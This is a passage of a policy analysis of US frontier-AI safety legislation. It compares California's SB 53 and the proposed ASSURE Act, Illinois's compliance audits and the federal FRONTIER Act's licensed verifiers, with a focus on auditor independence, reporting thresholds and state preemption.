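The strongest objection to leaving discrimination to employers is that it makes sense only if they can find out how a model behaves. Under the AI Act, even lower-tier providers must generally give documentation to companies that build on their models. California's transparency reports list a model's languages and intended uses but not the results of bias tests. An employer in Illinois is responsible for a model's discriminatory results, but these laws don't require the developer to explain the model to the employer. The states could close much of this gap by adding a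 few lines to the report, without classifying discrimination as a catastrophic risk.

Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that frontier developers can't and shouldn't do it alone. If Howell is right, the states shouldn't rely only on frontier laws and need better rules for hospitals, banks and employers, but they don't need to widen the frontier laws or change the definition of catastrophic risk.

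Rules on how AI models are used can be as onerous as rules on the models themselves, and are often much more so, according to a separate Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) on which of the two to regulate. A state that keeps its frontier law short may simply move the burden to thousands of smaller firms.

The numbers in the definition are harder to defend than the kinds of harm it covers. The cutoff of 50 people has no scientific basis, and requiring a single incident excludes harm that builds up slowly. These limits matter little for weapons or runaway systems, because precautions against an incident that kills more than 50 people will also guard against smaller ones. They matter more for fraud and hacking, where a model could do enormous total damage through many small incidents.

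### The first year in California

Only California's law has been in force long enough to assess. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call it a "critical first step" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. They say the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They think this approach suits AI because governments risk regulating it either too early, with rules that turn out not to work, or too late.

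They say California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. With the first two of these requests, they effectively concede that the "verify" half is underdeveloped, which is consistent with Americans for Responsible Innovation's criticism and with the text of the statute.

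The report's writers know the subject unusually well, partly because several have a stake in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose approach the report assesses, and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting system, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties are a reason to want an assessment from people who are less involved. They don't make the recommendations wrong, though, and the recommendations would increase scrutiny of companies.

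John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports the three laws' basic method. It calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. Bailey's argument rests on the drawbacks of prescriptive rules and would hold even if the state did little checking. Singer and colleagues consider checking essential, so for them a transparency law without a working system of evaluation is incomplete. The Illinois audit fits their view better than Bailey's, although it verifies procedures and does not test the models themselves.

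Neither report could draw on much official evidence. California exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law, and the first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints aren't due until January 2027. For now, outsiders can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, but not what companies have told the state in confidence.

One state may not know what the others have learned. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports securely through a platform that already exists for financial regulators. New York's law already lets its office pass such reports to other government bodies. This could help California, because a developer must report an incident to New York within 72 hours but has 15 days to report it to California.

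## US proposals for compulsory independent auditors

Illinois will require auditors to check whether an AI company followed its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. Two bills from 2026 would go further. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. California's ASSURE Act would have the state place evaluators inside the companies. Neither was law in early December 2026, and the federal bill as written would probably block the Californian one.

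### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with support from both parties. Like the state laws, it has a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. It then sorts developers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Tier | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Compulsory outside check |
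|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer moves up a tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue tests. The revenue test for the "large" tier is far easier to meet than the states' $500 million a year, so it would catch start-ups with modest sales. But a start-up that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, and one with $30 billion of spending and $4 billion of revenue would avoid the verifier requirement. Low sales seem a poor reason to exempt such a company, since its spending shows that it can afford the check. The lowest tier still has enforceable duties. A company there that failed to report a serious incident could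 be fined up to $1 million a day, whereas the state laws set no fine for small developers.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires this official to consider advances in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. The official could therefore find that dangerous models fell below the thresholds but have no power to include them.

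The bill copies most of the states' definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. It adds helping to develop a "cyber weapon", so a model that wrote the tools for a gang's attack on a power grid could fall under the definition even if people directed every step. Developers would also have to report any loss of control of a model, even if no one was injured. The definition still doesn't cover discrimination or election manipulation.

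### What the verifier would judge

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois clause, so the developer would again choose and pay its own auditor.

The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization", has a much harder job. It must judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", both for released models and for those the company uses internally. Risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of each. One natural way to apply this is to require

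B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass at a 4% chance, which few people would call acceptable. The bill doesn't specify how to value lives, or whether benefits to the developer's shareholders can offset risks to everyone else. Verifiers who understand viruses or network security have no special skill in forecasting economic benefits, and would probably have to rely on the developer's figures.

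To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will prescribe fixes. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The developer then chooses among the licensed verifiers. Compliance auditors' fees may not depend on the audit's result, but the bill leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to regulations. This is odd because a verifier's opinion matters more than an auditor's.

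Verifiers would get better access than most evaluators have now. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, subject to security rules "narrowly tailored" to protect confidential business information. A very large developer would risk a fine if it restricted a verifier's conversations with staff as tightly as OpenAI restricts Apollo Research's and this blocked information the verifier reasonably needed.

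### What follows a bad finding

The verifier must report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

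The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond, but no clause directly orders it to carry out the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary must write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, and if these are weak, a company could acknowledge an unfavourable opinion and continue without making the fixes.

If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could provisionally suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then under 90-day orders renewable on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

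The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In November, three other representatives published a competing outline, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

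### California's state-assigned evaluators

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The reason, according to the summary in her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), is that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold.

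According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, this would roughly triple the number of models covered. The strongest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Because this test does not depend on revenue, it would include the start-up that spends $5 billion and has no sales.

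Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. Mowshowitz reports that these risks would now include recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

The most important difference from the federal bill is that California would assign the embedded evaluators itself. A company couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one, as X appeared to do under the Digital Services Act. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't specify the evaluators' pay, qualifications or access. But even if companies funded them, evaluators would gain little by pleasing a company that couldn't rehire them.

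California's Office of Emergency Services could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one. The summary doesn't describe what would happen if an evaluator found poor safeguards but no emergency.

The bill has powerful supporters, including California's attorney general and the speaker of the Assembly, but the legislature won't debate it until 2027. Governor Newsom leaves office that January, so his successor would decide whether to sign or veto it.

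Congress could make that decision irrelevant. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which would rule out state-assigned evaluators. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state could argue that a law already in force isn't "new", but the sponsors clearly intend to cover existing laws.

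### Licences, public testing and legal protection

The two bills are part of a wider range of proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Besides requiring outside assessments, governments can regulate the assessors, test models themselves, or reward companies that volunteer to be assessed.

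California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two new laws, but other laws have to make the audits compulsory. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars anyone not on it from doing audits that state law requires. A California Assembly committee described SB 813's verifiers as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance.

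Government testing, which the EU's AI Act already allows, avoids the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit. Its main drawback is that agencies must recruit from the same small group of specialists as AI companies, which can pay far more. Under California's plan to assign outside evaluators, the state would not have to employ them all directly.

Under a voluntary scheme, a company that passed an audit would get some protection from later lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 offered this to certified developers. The protection gives companies a financial reason to take part, but also a reason to seek whichever certificate is easiest to get. Even a poor audit would make it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

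The FRONTIER Act would give legal protection to verifiers instead of developers. People could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection is probably necessary, because no small research organisation could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But this version is too generous, because it would protect a verifier that was grossly careless but not dishonest.

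### Supporters and opponents

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment. The company had also backed SB 813 and AB 1405, and wanted "mandatory, capability-based" national rules. The FRONTIER Act's tiers, however, depend on compute and money instead of capability. The act would also free OpenAI from stricter state rules, which gives the company a commercial reason to support it.

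Some employees have supported the ASSURE Act more strongly than their companies have. Mowshowitz cites two OpenAI researchers who welcomed it and one at Google DeepMind who hoped Google would back it. Mowshowitz also strongly supports it, provided the legislature fixes some technical problems.

The safety groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project co-sponsored the ASSURE Act. Encode also supports a tougher California bill, SB 27, which could limit the computing power companies use for AI research. Embedded evaluators seem fairly moderate compared with that proposal.

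The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more varied expertise, but only if they are carefully designed. Other advocates have worried more about losing state protections. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported in June that labour unions and consumer advocates objected.

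The newer bill partly addresses that objection. States could still enforce civil rights law against an employer that used a biased hiring model. They could probably also require the model's developer to test for bias, because the ban covers only catastrophic risk. However, the bill preserves civil rights law on the condition that states impose no obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. Developers would surely cite that condition in court.

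The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also worry about conflicting state rules, and they want to spare smaller firms. Representative Scott Franklin argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

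### Whether paid auditors go easy on their clients

The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

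The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment. An AI company's safeguards are also much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, but that probably makes the problem worse for AI, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false measurement.

This evidence favours California's approach to appointment. The FRONTIER Act keeps the arrangement that failed in Gujarat but adds some protections. The Under Secretary can order further assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, much like the repeated measurements in Gujarat. A verifier also loses its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't make. This penalty gives verifiers a strong incentive to be honest, but it may apply only after something has gone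 wrong.

Having few clients adds to the pressure on verifiers. If only six companies were "very large" and a verifier worked for two of them, losing one could halve its income from this work. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that without records made at the time and "truly independent verification", oversight starts too late. Congress could address much of this by letting the Under Secretary assign verifiers from the licensed pool and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of registration.

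### Whether there is anything to audit against

The lack of agreed standards is a much bigger problem when a verifier judges adequacy than when it audits compliance, because a compliance audit uses the company's own framework as the standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts agree little about the main risks or how they might arise. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, but lets each verifier propose its own methods. Two licensed verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and the company could hire the one with the easier tests.

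Still, outsiders can find serious problems without a complete standard. METR and Redwood Research didn't need an agreed measure of catastrophic risk to see that OpenAI's unmonitored reinforcement learning runs were a gap. Evaluators can already report such failures with confidence, but they can't yet show as confidently that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, so a favourable opinion under the FRONTIER Act would deserve less trust than an unfavourable one.

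Under the bill, very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. This avoids requiring checks that nobody is qualified to perform, but an administration could postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing no verifiers.
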